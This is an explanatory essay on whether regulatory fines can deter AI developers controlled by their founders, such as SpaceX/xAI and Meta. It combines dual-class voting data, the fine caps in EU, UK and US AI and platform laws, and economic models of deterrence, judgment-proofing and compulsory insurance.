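# Whether regulatory penalties can discipline founder-controlled AI developers

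## Which AI developers are controlled by their founders, and what fines can they face?

A regulatory penalty is money that a public authority makes a company pay for breaking a rule. The European Union, Britain and some American states rely heavily on such penalties in their laws on online platforms, personal data and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Fines are usually expected to work by lowering profits, so that shareholders who lose money press the managers to comply or elect a board that will replace them. At some companies that build advanced AI systems, one founder holds enough votes to choose the board, so the other shareholders cannot elect a different one or remove the founder. Under this arrangement, called founder control, it is unclear whether a fine on the company still deters anyone.

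### How a founder can sell most of a company and keep control of it

An ordinary share carries both cash-flow rights and control rights. Cash-flow rights are the holder's share of the company's profits and losses, which economists often write as α. Control rights are the holder's share of the votes, plus any special power to appoint or remove directors. When every share carries one vote, the two match, so anyone who wants 51% of the votes has to own 51% of the equity and bear 51% of every loss.

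Dual-class shares break that link. The company issues one class of shares with extra votes, usually to its founders, and sells the public another class with fewer votes or none. *The Social Costs (and Benefits) of Dual-Class Stock* (Shill, 2023) attributes the appeal of this structure to founders' need to raise capital early in a company's life without giving up control. Investors accept the weaker voting rights because they want a stake in a promising company.

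Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founder holds 100 Class B shares with ten votes each, and the public holds 900 Class A shares with one vote each. The founder then has 1,000 of the 1,900 votes (52.6%) but only 10% of the equity. The wedge is the gap between these two percentages, here 42.6 points. If a regulator fines the company $100 million, the founder bears $10 million of the loss and public shareholders bear $90 million, but they still cannot outvote the founder.

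A founder who owns a fraction *s* of all the shares, entirely in ten-vote stock, while everyone else holds one-vote stock, has 10*s*/(1 + 9*s*) of the votes. This is a majority when *s* exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1% of the equity. Some companies give founders much more voting power for their equity. Shill's example is Snapchat, where the public shares carry no votes and the founders had 99% of the votes with 9% of the equity.

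Dual-class shares have become common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Ritter also found that dual-class technology companies beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, which may help to explain why investors keep buying. But good returns for shareholders are weak evidence about whether fines work, because regulators fine companies mainly for harm to other people. Shill makes a related complaint that academics have mostly debated whether dual-class shares hurt investors and have neglected harm outside the company.

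### The two clearest cases: xAI and Meta

Whoever controls SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, also controls his AI developer, xAI, which makes the Grok models and owns the social network X. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026).

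SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June 2026. According to its preliminary prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the listing. The figure is 84.4% in the document's ownership table, which includes shares he could acquire by exercising options. Musk's power comes from his 93.6% holding of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each.

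Musk would be hard to remove even if he held less of the overall vote. Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five of the eight. Removing Musk from the board, or as chief executive or chairman, takes a majority of the Class B votes, so in practice no one else can remove him. A rival could not easily build up a Class B stake, because SpaceX may issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain permitted entities, and a Class B share becomes an ordinary one-vote share on almost any sale to an outsider. The bylaws also restrict shareholder lawsuits, a separate check that matters for proposals to reform governance.

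Musk's cash-flow rights are harder to determine. The Next Web put his stake at about 42% of the equity in April 2026, before the listing. The Standard's *Musk discloses 484pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026) gives 48.4% for 30 June. Most of the difference seems to come from which shares are counted. The higher figure includes 350 million shares under option and 1.30 billion restricted Class B shares, which Musk can already vote but will keep only if he and the company meet performance and other conditions. Excluding both groups, the share counts in the prospectus give Musk roughly 4.8 billion of 11.8 billion shares after the offering, or about 40%.

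The wedge at SpaceX is between 34 and 42 percentage points, depending on how one treats shares that carry votes now and money later. That is large, but Musk's α is also large, so a fine on SpaceX costs him much more per dollar than the simple example above suggests. These numbers may change, because SpaceX and Tesla, Musk's car company, were still discussing a combination in early December 2026 and had not settled terms, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026).

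Meta, which develops AI models alongside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has a wider wedge. On 1 April 2026 its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, held 341.8 million Class B shares, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). Each carries ten votes, so he had 60.8% of the votes with only 13.5% of the roughly 2.54 billion shares, a wedge of about 47 points. Both figures have changed little since 2023, when Shill recorded 61.1% of the votes and 13% of the equity. Zuckerberg doesn't need a special clause on removal like Musk's, because a majority of the combined vote is enough to elect the board.

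Meta's other shareholders have tried to change this. At the annual meeting in May 2026, a proposal against the dual-class structure won 26.5% of the vote, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. The board had recommended voting against it. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against the proposal and every other shareholder voted, about 68% of the votes he does not hold were in favour. If fewer of the others voted, that percentage was higher. Probably at least two thirds of the outside votes supported the change, but the outside shareholders did not have enough votes to pass it.

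### Developers that no single founder controls

Alphabet, the parent of Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has the same kind of shares but two founders. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control 52% of the votes and own less than 11% of the equity, according to a shareholder proposal in *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a page from the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network. Shill's breakdown for 2023 gives Page 26.3% of the votes and Brin 25%. Neither could decide a vote alone, so each can check the other, and if they disagreed, the public shareholders would decide between them. Both were still standing for the board in June 2026, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). As long as the two founders agree, outside shareholders who are unhappy about a fine are almost as powerless at Alphabet as at Meta.

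Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Lichtenberg describes five classes of stock, of which the public can buy only Class A. A single Class F share, owned by a holding company that belongs to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything that shareholders decide. It has no economic rights, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. If a majority of the co-founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven co-founders in the holding company. Anthropic warns Class A holders in the prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

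The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees, elects a majority of Anthropic's directors through a single Class T share that, like the Class F share, has no economic rights. The Class F share helps to elect only the remaining directors, so it does not give the co-founders control of the board. Anthropic's partners Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have economic rights but almost no votes.

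In one respect Anthropic separates votes from money more than Meta does, because the shares that decide the vote bear none of the loss from a fine. The co-founders do bear some of the loss through their other holdings, which include about 240 million Class A shares each. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund of its own. That implies a total of around 17 billion shares, of which the seven co-founders together hold roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their holding. No one person at Anthropic can choose the board, and a board with a trust-elected majority could dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic is therefore not founder-controlled in the sense that matters here, though its public shareholders have hardly more say than Meta's.

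OpenAI has no dominant founder-shareholder. Since a restructuring in October 2025, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has held the power to appoint and remove the directors of the business, and has owned about a quarter of its equity. The earlier non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but reinstated him within days after employees and investors objected. Altman's position depends more on influence than on votes, and though that influence can be strong, it doesn't legally prevent his removal.

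DeepSeek, a private Chinese developer, publishes no proxy statement. Press reports in early 2025, based on Chinese company records, put founder Liang Wenfeng's stake at about 84%, though new investors may have changed that figure since. If it is still roughly right, there is little or no wedge between Liang's control and his financial stake. Nobody can remove him, but he would bear most of any fine. This makes DeepSeek a useful comparison with Musk and Zuckerberg, who are secure in their posts and also share their losses with other people, two facts that are easy to confuse.

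Musk at SpaceX and Zuckerberg at Meta are therefore the clear cases of one person controlling a company with a share of the votes substantially larger than his share of the equity. Liang probably also controls his company, but without a substantial gap between the two shares.

### The largest fines that regulators can impose

The table lists the main penalties these developers face under the law as of December 2026. "Turnover" means a company's annual revenue, and a turnover cap is a maximum fine set as a percentage of it.

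| Law and conduct | Maximum fine | Enforcer | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties of developers of general-purpose AI models (Article 101) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
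| EU AI Act, prohibited practices (Article 99) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Mainly national market surveillance authorities | First bans since February 2025, fines since August 2025 |
| EU Digital Services Act, duties of online platforms | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | European Commission for the duties specific to the largest platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU); national regulators for smaller ones | Since August 2023 for the first of the largest platforms, since February 2024 for the rest |
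| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the most serious breaches | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | National data protection authorities | Since May 2018 |
| UK Online Safety Act | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Ofcom, the communications regulator | Illegal-content duties since March 2025, child-safety duties since July 2025 |
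| California's SB 53, safety and transparency duties of large frontier developers | $1 million per violation | California Attorney General | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, similar duties | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | New York Attorney General | From January 2027 |

The two rows for the AI Act cover different conduct. The duties for general-purpose models include technical documentation, a copyright policy and, for the most capable models, assessing and reducing serious risks. The prohibited practices are uses of AI such as some forms of manipulation and social scoring. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's separate duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also added "nudification" apps to the prohibited practices, and the European Commission announced in December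 2026 that this ban had begun to apply.

The Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act mainly regulate platforms and search engines. They matter for Meta and SpaceX because both companies run large social networks alongside their AI businesses, and the Commission has already fined X under the Digital Services Act. A developer that only sold access to a model would face less risk of penalties under either law.

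The European and British caps rise with a company's revenue, unlike the American ones. Meta had revenue of $200.97 billion in 2025 and an operating profit of $83.28 billion. On that revenue, the cap for general-purpose models comes to about $6 billion, the GDPR cap to $8 billion, the Digital Services Act cap to $12 billion and the cap for prohibited practices to $14 billion. The British cap could reach $20 billion, though it would probably be lower because "qualifying" revenue excludes income from services that the Act doesn't cover. A $1 million penalty under SB 53 equals about two and a half minutes of Meta's revenue. A prosecutor could count several violations, but matching the lowest European cap would take about 6,000.

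The maximum fine for xAI may depend on whether the turnover of SpaceX, which bought it, is also counted. The GDPR takes its concept of an "undertaking" from competition law, so a fine can be based on the turnover of the whole corporate group. If regulators also treated SpaceX and xAI as one undertaking under the AI Act, revenue from SpaceX's launch and satellite business would raise the 3% cap. The Next Web put that revenue at $15 billion to $16 billion in 2025, which would add roughly $450 million to $480 million to the cap.

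The two American laws are also less secure. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. In June 2026, SpaceX still listed both SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws that may impose requirements on it. A successful federal challenge would remove the only laws in the table aimed specifically at American frontier developers, but their fines are so small that this would barely change the financial threat to Meta or SpaceX.

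These figures are maximums, and regulators usually fine companies well below them. If Meta paid the full $12 billion under the Digital Services Act and its value fell by the same amount, Zuckerberg would bear 13.5% of the loss, about $1.6 billion, and the other shareholders would bear about $10.4 billion. The other shareholders don't have enough votes to change the company's conduct. Zuckerberg does, but he may have his own reasons to think the conduct is worth his share of the cost. It is therefore unclear whether even the maximum fine would change his decision.

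## How large must a fine be to deter a company?

Economists usually start with a simpler company than Meta or SpaceX, treating it as one decision-maker who wants only profit and bears the whole of any fine. Gary Becker laid the foundation for this approach in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), where he assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from doing so than from spending their time and money another way. They need no special criminal motive, so the same reasoning covers burglary, tax evasion and a company that skips a safety test.

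### The basic calculation

Let *g* be the company's gain from a violation, *F* the fine, and *p* the probability that a regulator discovers the violation, imposes the fine and collects it. The company gets *g* either way and loses *F* with probability *p*, so its expected profit is *g* − *pF*. If it cares only about the average outcome, the fine deters the violation when

*pF* ≥ *g*, or equivalently *F* ≥ *g*/*p*.

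The factor 1/*p* is the multiplier. It makes up for all the times the company would get away with it.

Suppose a developer saves $200 million by releasing a model without the required safety tests, and has a one in four chance of paying a fine. The fine has to be at least $800 million to cancel the expected gain. A $200 million fine has an expected cost of only $50 million, so skipping the tests is still worth $150 million. If the company pays five years later and could earn 10% a year on the money in the meantime, the fine has to be about $1.3 billion.

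Nobody has a good estimate of *p* for AI laws, most of which are too new to have an enforcement record. As a rough comparison, *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) cites an estimate that only a third of frauds at large public companies are ever discovered. That implies a multiplier of at least three, or six if only half of the discovered cases end in a fine that the company pays. For some AI duties, such as publishing a safety policy, *p* is probably much higher because anyone can see whether a developer has complied, but it is harder for outsiders to tell whether the developer ran its tests honestly.

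A regulator can raise *pF* by catching more violators or by fining them more. Becker pointed out that larger fines are much cheaper, because detection uses inspectors and court time while a fine only transfers money. Taken literally, this favours enormous fines and very few inspectors. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) show that if violators are indifferent to risk, the best fine takes everything they own. They also show that a regulator with a limited budget should tolerate some harmful violations, because catching the last few costs more than the harm it would prevent.

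Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. In that case *p* falls as *F* rises, and doubling the fine less than doubles the deterrent. Deterrence also depends on the offender's attitude to risk. In Becker's model, raising *p* by a given percentage deters more than raising *F* by the same percentage only if the offender likes taking risks. Shareholders with money in many companies are probably close to indifferent to risk, but a founder whose fortune is in one company may not be.

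### Should the fine follow the harm or the gain?

A fine of *g*/*p* is the smallest that will deter a violation. Some violations do less harm than they would cost to prevent, so this is not always the right fine. Polinsky and Shavell's optimal fine is *h*/*p*, where *h* is the harm. The expected fine then equals the harm, so the company commits the violation only when it gains more than others lose.

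In the example above, if skipping the tests causes $1 billion of harm on average, the fine should be $4 billion. If the average harm is only $100 million, the fine should be $400 million. In that case the company would skip the tests, because the $200 million it saves exceeds the expected fine of $100 million, and society would be $100 million better off. An $800 million fine based on the gain would have forced the company to run tests that cost more than the harm they prevented.

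Regulators could base a fine on either the harm or the gain if they measured both correctly and punished only violations where the harm exceeded the gain. But they make mistakes, and *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) shows that mistakes about the gain are much more dangerous than mistakes about the harm. Suppose someone gains $1,000 from an act and a court puts the gain at $950. A gain-based penalty leaves a $50 profit, so the person goes ahead whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. With a harm-based penalty, a court could underestimate a $200,000 harm very badly and still deter the act.

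They also modeled a million people whose gains and harms were each spread evenly between $1 and $100. When people knew in advance about errors of up to $1 in measuring both amounts, the net social benefit fell by 32% under gain-based penalties and by less than 1% under harm-based ones. Even with errors of up to $25 in measuring harm, the benefit fell by only 4% under harm-based penalties.

Gain-based penalties have another weakness if the authorities act only after harm occurs. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, an act earns $100 and has a 50% chance of causing $500 of harm. Someone who must give up the gain only when the harm happens expects to pay $50 and goes ahead. If they must pay for the harm instead, they expect to pay $250, which is more than the act earns, so they don't go ahead.

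Harm-based fines fail when nobody can measure the harm, or when it is more than the company can pay. Both are likely with advanced AI, where the harm from a violation may be a slightly higher chance of a serious cyberattack. As a compromise, Polinsky and Shavell suggest fining the company its estimated gain plus a margin large enough to cover likely errors. Harm-based fines may also backfire. In a model by Admati and colleagues, shareholders respond to fines by changing the manager's pay so that profitable misconduct stays attractive, and a fine based on harm can then lead to more harm than one based on profit. This applies when enforcement is too weak to make misconduct unprofitable, which may well be the case for AI developers.

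The turnover caps in European and British law are based on neither quantity. A developer with low revenue and a very high valuation may gain a great deal from a breach, but its maximum fine will be small.

### When a company treats a fine as a price

A company that compares *g* with *pF* treats a fine as the cost of an option, whereas most people think of it as a punishment for doing something forbidden. Robert Cooter, a law professor at Berkeley, explained the difference in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), which the magazine *Regulation* summarised in *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985). He defined a price as money that people pay for doing what is permitted and a sanction as a penalty for doing what is forbidden.

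A price rises gradually with the amount of the activity, while a sanction makes the cost jump as soon as someone crosses a legal line. Most people stay well clear of a large jump, so their behavior changes little when its size changes moderately but a lot when the line moves. Cooter therefore recommends prices when officials can measure the harm in each case but don't know how much of the activity is best, and sanctions when they know what people should do but can't measure the harm.

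AI safety duties look more like the second case, though officials are often also unsure what developers should do. Either way, a sanction works as Cooter describes only if the jump is larger than the gain from crossing the line. If the expected fine is smaller than the gain, a profit-seeking company will treat it as a price and pay it, even if the statute calls it a sanction.

The best-known evidence that people can react to a fine in this way comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten private centres for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind when they were late. After counting late arrivals for four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres but not at the other four. Parents who were at least ten minutes late paid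 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, compared with a monthly fee of about $380.

The six centres averaged 8 late arrivals a week before the fine, about 16 while it was in force, and nearly 19 after the researchers removed it at the start of week 17. The average at the four comparison centres fell gradually from 10 to about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini's preferred explanation is that parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and held back in case it was something serious. Once they saw the fine, they concluded that nothing worse would follow, and removing it didn't restore their uncertainty. A low legal cap on fines could have a similar effect on a company that had feared something worse.

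Gneezy and Rustichini's study of Haifa day-care centers is weak evidence about large companies. The fine was tiny, and they accept that a very large one would have stopped the lateness. Later survey experiments in the United States did not reproduce the result. People who read about a day-care fine said they would be late less often. A French city that fined late parents also got a different result. Its fine rose with the parents' income and the length of the delay, and the city could exclude the child as a last resort.

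### When the company cannot pay enough

Becker recognised that fines alone are insufficient when the harm exceeds the offender's resources, and thought that prison or another punishment would have to supplement them. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed the same difficulty for accidents. A person or company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full amount for which a court finds it liable. It can lose only what it has, so it takes precautions as if the harm could be no larger than its assets.

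Because of the multiplier, a company may be unable to pay the right fine even if it could pay for the harm. Suppose a company with $2 billion of assets does $1 billion of harm and has a one in four chance of having to pay. The right fine is $4 billion, but the most the company can lose is $2 billion, or $500 million on average. It will therefore still commit any violation that earns more than that, even one that costs other people $1 billion. A company can also make itself judgment-proof on purpose by putting a risky business into a subsidiary with few assets.

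Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, based the necessary fine on the company's gain from an offence instead of the harm it causes. Suppose a company worth $10 million can make $1 million by breaking the law. If its chance of being caught is below 10%, the fine needed to deter it is more than $10 million, which it cannot pay. Coffee called this the deterrence trap. Coffee also noted that courts are reluctant to impose very large fines because they hurt innocent employees and creditors. One proposed remedy was an "equity fine", under which the company gives the state new shares instead of cash. The penalty can then be well above the company's cash reserves, but not above its total value.

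Meta could easily afford a fine large enough to deter ordinary breaches. Suppose it could gain $10 billion from a violation and had a one in three chance of being fined. The fine would need to be $30 billion, or 36% of Meta's 2025 operating profit. For SpaceX, $30 billion is more than a year's revenue, but only 2.4% of the combined company's $1.25 trillion valuation when it merged with xAI in February 2026. It could probably raise the money by selling shares. However, for most AI violations, the law does not allow a fine anywhere near that size against either company.

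### How small are the legal caps?

If the law caps a fine at a share *c* of annual revenue *R*, and the company has a probability *p* of paying, the expected fine is at most *pcR*. The EU AI Act sets a 3% cap for general-purpose models, so with a one in three chance of paying, the expected fine is at most 1% of a year's revenue. Any violation worth more than that is profitable, even if the regulator always imposes the maximum.

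The cap is even smaller relative to the value of a company that is expected to earn most of its profits in the future. If investors value a developer at 50 times its revenue, a fine of 3% of revenue is 0.06% of its value. SpaceX's valuation is roughly that high relative to its revenue, but Meta's isn't.

| | Developer valued at 50 times revenue | SpaceX | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $1 billion | about $15.5 billion | $201 billion |
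| Company value | $50 billion | $1.25 trillion | about $1.5 trillion |
| 3% cap | $30 million | $465 million | $6.0 billion |
| Cap as a share of value | 0.06% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Largest gain that the cap deters, if *p* = 1/3 | $10 million | $155 million | $2.0 billion |

The SpaceX column uses the midpoint of The Next Web's estimate for 2025 launch and satellite revenue. Even if X and xAI brought the total to $20 billion, the cap would be $600 million, or 0.05% of the company's value. The cap would be far lower if regulators counted only xAI's own revenue. The Meta column assumes a share price of $600. At any price between $500 and $800, the cap is 0.3% to 0.5% of Meta's value.

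The cap can also be compared with what the companies spend on building AI. Meta's capital expenditure was about $72 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine equals about a month of that spending. In January 2026 Meta forecast capital expenditure of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, and at that rate the same fine would equal two to three weeks of spending. xAI reportedly spent $7.8 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2025. The maximum fine for SpaceX would have equaled about 16 days of that spending.

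The caps look small in these comparisons, but whether they deter depends on *g*, the gain from the particular violation. Suppose a developer skips a required risk assessment and releases a model three months early. If the model brings in $1 billion a month and 40% of that is left after running costs, the gain is $1.2 billion. If the chance of paying is one in three, the maximum expected fine is $2.0 billion for Meta, which would deter the violation, and $155 million for SpaceX, which is far too little.

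The gain could be much larger if an early release wins users who stay, or persuades investors that the company is ahead. A 0.5% increase in company value would be worth about $7.6 billion to Meta and $6.3 billion to SpaceX. Both gains exceed the maximum fine under the 3% cap, even if detection is certain. It is very hard to say whether a three-month lead is worth 0.5%. If competitors release similar models within weeks, most of the advantage disappears, and the $1.2 billion figure is probably more accurate.

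However, misconduct can cost a company more than a single capped fine. A company may break several laws at once, and the Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act have higher caps. Regulators can also fine a company again if the violation continues. Misconduct may also drive away customers, a loss that no law caps. But Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that markets discipline companies mainly for accidents that hurt their own customers, and much less for harm to outsiders. Outsiders would bear much of the damage from a serious AI accident.

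### Why catastrophic harm is different

Suppose releasing a model carries a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, for an expected harm of $10 billion. A precaution that removes the risk and costs $2 billion is clearly worth taking. But a company worth $1.25 trillion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $1.25 billion. It saves $750 million on average by going without the precaution, even if a court would certainly make it pay everything it has. A larger fine after the event wouldn't change this, because the company couldn't pay it. If the catastrophe is bad enough, there may also be no working court to collect the fine.

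The most direct answer is to fine the company for the missing precaution, before any harm occurs. The AI Act works this way, since its fines apply to breaches of duty whether or not anyone is harmed. The fine then has to outweigh only the $750 million, so with a one in two chance of detection, $1.5 billion is enough. This is a tiny fraction of $10 trillion, and Meta's 3% cap would allow it, though SpaceX's cap of about $465 million would not. The approach also relies on the regulator knowing which precautions are necessary, which is often uncertain for the most capable models.

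Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that when an AI system causes a limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took. The developer, which probably knows more about its system than the regulator does, would then have a reason to work out for itself which precautions to take.

For this to work, the extra damages have to equal the expected catastrophic harm divided by the chance of a near miss. The expected harm in the example is $10 billion, so if one release in ten leads to a near miss, the damages are $100 billion. The company could pay that, though with difficulty. If only one release in a hundred leads to a near miss, the damages are $1 trillion, and the company is almost judgment-proof again. The proposal therefore helps most with dangers that often cause near misses before a catastrophe,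 and hardly at all with dangers that cause none.

Courts would also have to estimate the probability of something that never happened. In the United States, the Constitution also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that awards of ten or more times the actual loss will rarely be acceptable. A near miss that did $100 million of damage would normally support less than $1 billion in punitive damages, about a hundredth of what the example requires.

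One way to address a developer's lack of money is to require insurance for damage far beyond its own assets. The insurer would charge more for a riskier model or refuse to cover it. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance improves incentives when insurers can observe how careful their customers are. When they can't, it makes incentives worse, because customers pay the same premium however careful they are and no longer bear the loss. A mandate can also shut out companies that have few assets but whose activities are worthwhile.

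Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, thinks that insurers could discipline AI developers under a narrow mandate to insure against only catastrophic risks. Ideally, the mandate would lead to one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned by the developers it covers. That insurer would have a strong reason to inspect its members and pay for safety research. Trout would bar "pure captives", insurers that a single company sets up to cover only itself, because a company as rich as Meta could otherwise comply on paper by moving the risk from one of its own accounts to another.

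Compulsory insurance has two serious problems. Insurers set prices from past losses, and AI catastrophes have no such record. The amount of cover is also limited. American nuclear operators have had compulsory insurance since the 1950s, and their combined pool is about $16 billion, which would pay for less than 0.2% of the damage in the $10 trillion example. Above the insured amount, the developer is as judgment-proof as before. Many legal systems also forbid companies to insure against regulatory fines, so a mandate would mostly affect how developers weigh accidents and do little to deter deliberate breaches.

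For a founder-controlled company, however, compulsory insurance has an advantage over a fine, because an insurer that dislikes the company's safety practices can refuse to renew the policy, and the founder cannot outvote the insurer. If the law forbids the company to operate without cover, the founder has to satisfy the insurer or stop operating.

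## Does founder control make a fine weigh more or less?

The calculations so far treat a company as one decision-maker that pays the whole fine. In practice, the person who decides whether to skip the safety tests usually pays only part of it. At a founder-controlled company, that part is fairly easy to work out, but deterrence also depends on what the founder wants besides money.

### How a fine reaches the managers of a widely held company

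In a widely held company, no shareholder has enough votes to control the board, and the managers own little of the stock. A chief executive with 0.4% of the shares loses $400,000 when the company pays a $100 million fine. The other shareholders lose $99.6 million, and the usual theory relies on them to act. They can vote out the board, change the chief executive's pay, or press the directors to monitor the managers more closely.

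Goshen and Hamdani (2016), in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, point out that shareholders often struggle to use this power, because companies can adopt takeover defences and directors can make themselves hard to vote out. Some chief executives are also safe without special shares. According to *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023), a "superstar" has great power over the board because people believe nobody else could produce the same returns.

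The theory also assumes that shareholders want the misconduct to stop. They may prefer it to continue if it is still profitable after the fine. Admati and colleagues model this case with a manager who divides a company's resources between a beneficial activity and a harmful one. Both activities make money, with diminishing returns. The shareholders cannot write a contract that orders misconduct, but they choose what fraction of the profits the manager receives. The manager dislikes effort and works only as hard as that fraction makes worthwhile.

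In the paper's numerical example, profit before any fine is 4√*x* + 3√*y*, where *x* and *y* are the fractions of resources in the beneficial and harmful activities. The harm to society is 15√*y*. The table shows what happens when the government fines the company 0.4√*y*.

| | Manager's share of profits | Resources in harmful activity | Profit after fine | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 0.40% | 36% | 5.00 | 9.00 |
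| Fine, manager's share unchanged | 0.40% | 26% | 4.53 | 7.65 |
| Fine, manager's share adjusted | 0.42% | 30% | 4.77 | 8.17 |

The fine makes the harmful activity less rewarding, so the manager does less of it and works less overall. Shareholders then raise the manager's share to restore the effort, but some of that effort goes back into the harmful activity. This increase cancels almost two fifths of the reduction in harm. If the fine is at least 3√*y*, the whole profit from the harmful activity, shareholders set the manager's share so that the activity stops.

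A stricter rule can even increase the harm. Suppose the company pays a flat fine of 0.25 whenever the harmful activity uses more than a set share of its resources. With a limit of 12%, complying costs less than the fine, and the harm is about 5.2. Lowering the limit to 5% makes complying cost more than the fine, so the company pays the fine, goes back to putting 36% of its resources into the activity, and causes harm of 9.

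These figures show that dispersed ownership doesn't guarantee deterrence. They come from a very simple pay contract, so they don't show how often real boards behave like this. The right benchmark for a founder is the best case under dispersed ownership, in which shareholders make the managers behave like a single owner who cares only about profit. A fine then deters when *pF* ≥ *g*, as in Becker's model.

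### The founder's calculation

A founder with a majority of the votes doesn't need the other shareholders to agree. As before, α is the founder's share of profits and losses. The private benefit of a violation, *b*, is whatever the founder gains from it that other shareholders do not, such as fame, power or progress towards a personal mission. Its dollar value is the most the founder would pay for it out of their own pocket.

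If the company commits the violation, the founder's expected payoff is

α(*g* − *pF*) + *b*.

The founder goes ahead if this is positive. The violation is therefore deterred only if

*pF* ≥ *g* + *b*/α.

The founder bears only a fraction α of each dollar of the fine but keeps all of the private benefit *b*, so it takes 1/α dollars of expected fine to cancel each dollar of *b*.

Suppose a violation earns the company $100 million. The table compares a sole owner with founders who hold 42% and 13% of the equity, roughly Musk's stake in SpaceX and Zuckerberg's in Meta.

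| Expected fine needed to deter | Sole owner (α = 1) | α = 0.42 | α = 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder gains nothing extra (*b* = 0) | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Founder values the violation (*b* = $50 million) | $150 million | $219 million | $485 million |
| Founder dislikes the violation (*b* = −$10 million) | $90 million | $76 million | $23 million |

In the first row, a founder who cares only about money weighs the fine exactly as a sole owner would, because α reduces the gain and the fine by the same proportion. The wedge matters only when the founder also has a nonfinancial reason to commit or avoid the violation.

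If the chance of paying is one in three, the actual fine in the middle row would have to be $450 million for the sole owner and about $1.45 billion for the founder with 13%. The uncertainty about Musk's stake makes little difference, since the expected fine has to be $225 million if he holds 40% and $203 million if he holds 48.4%.

This condition applies an inequality from Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, who were studying investment decisions and not fines. In their model, a controller chooses between project X and project Y. Each has a total value *V*, which includes a private benefit *B* that only the controller receives. The controller chooses X if

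α(*V*<sub>X</sub> − *B*<sub>X</sub>) + *B*<sub>X</sub> > α(*V*<sub>Y</sub> − *B*<sub>Y</sub>) + *B*<sub>Y</sub>.

If X is breaking the rule and Y is complying, X gives the shareholders as a group *g* − *pF* more than Y, and gives the founder a further *b*. Substituting these values into the inequality gives the founder's condition.

In their example, the worse project gives the controller an extra private benefit equal to 3% of its value. A controller with half the equity rejects the better project only if it is worth less than 3% more than the worse one, but with a tenth of the equity, that threshold rises to 27%. By the same formula, the threshold is 4.5% for Musk's 40% stake and about 19% for Zuckerberg's 13.5%.

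The distortion therefore grows much faster as the stake gets smaller. With a private benefit of $50 million, a fall in α from 50% to 40% raises the required expected fine by $25 million, while a fall from 20% to 10% raises it by $250 million. Bebchuk and colleagues also show that controllers with small stakes are reluctant to sell parts of the business. If an asset's private benefit is 5% of its value, a controller with half the equity will sell for 5% more than the asset is worth, but one with a tenth will demand 45% more. A founder with a small stake may therefore be especially slow to give up a product, even if dropping it is the cheapest way to comply.

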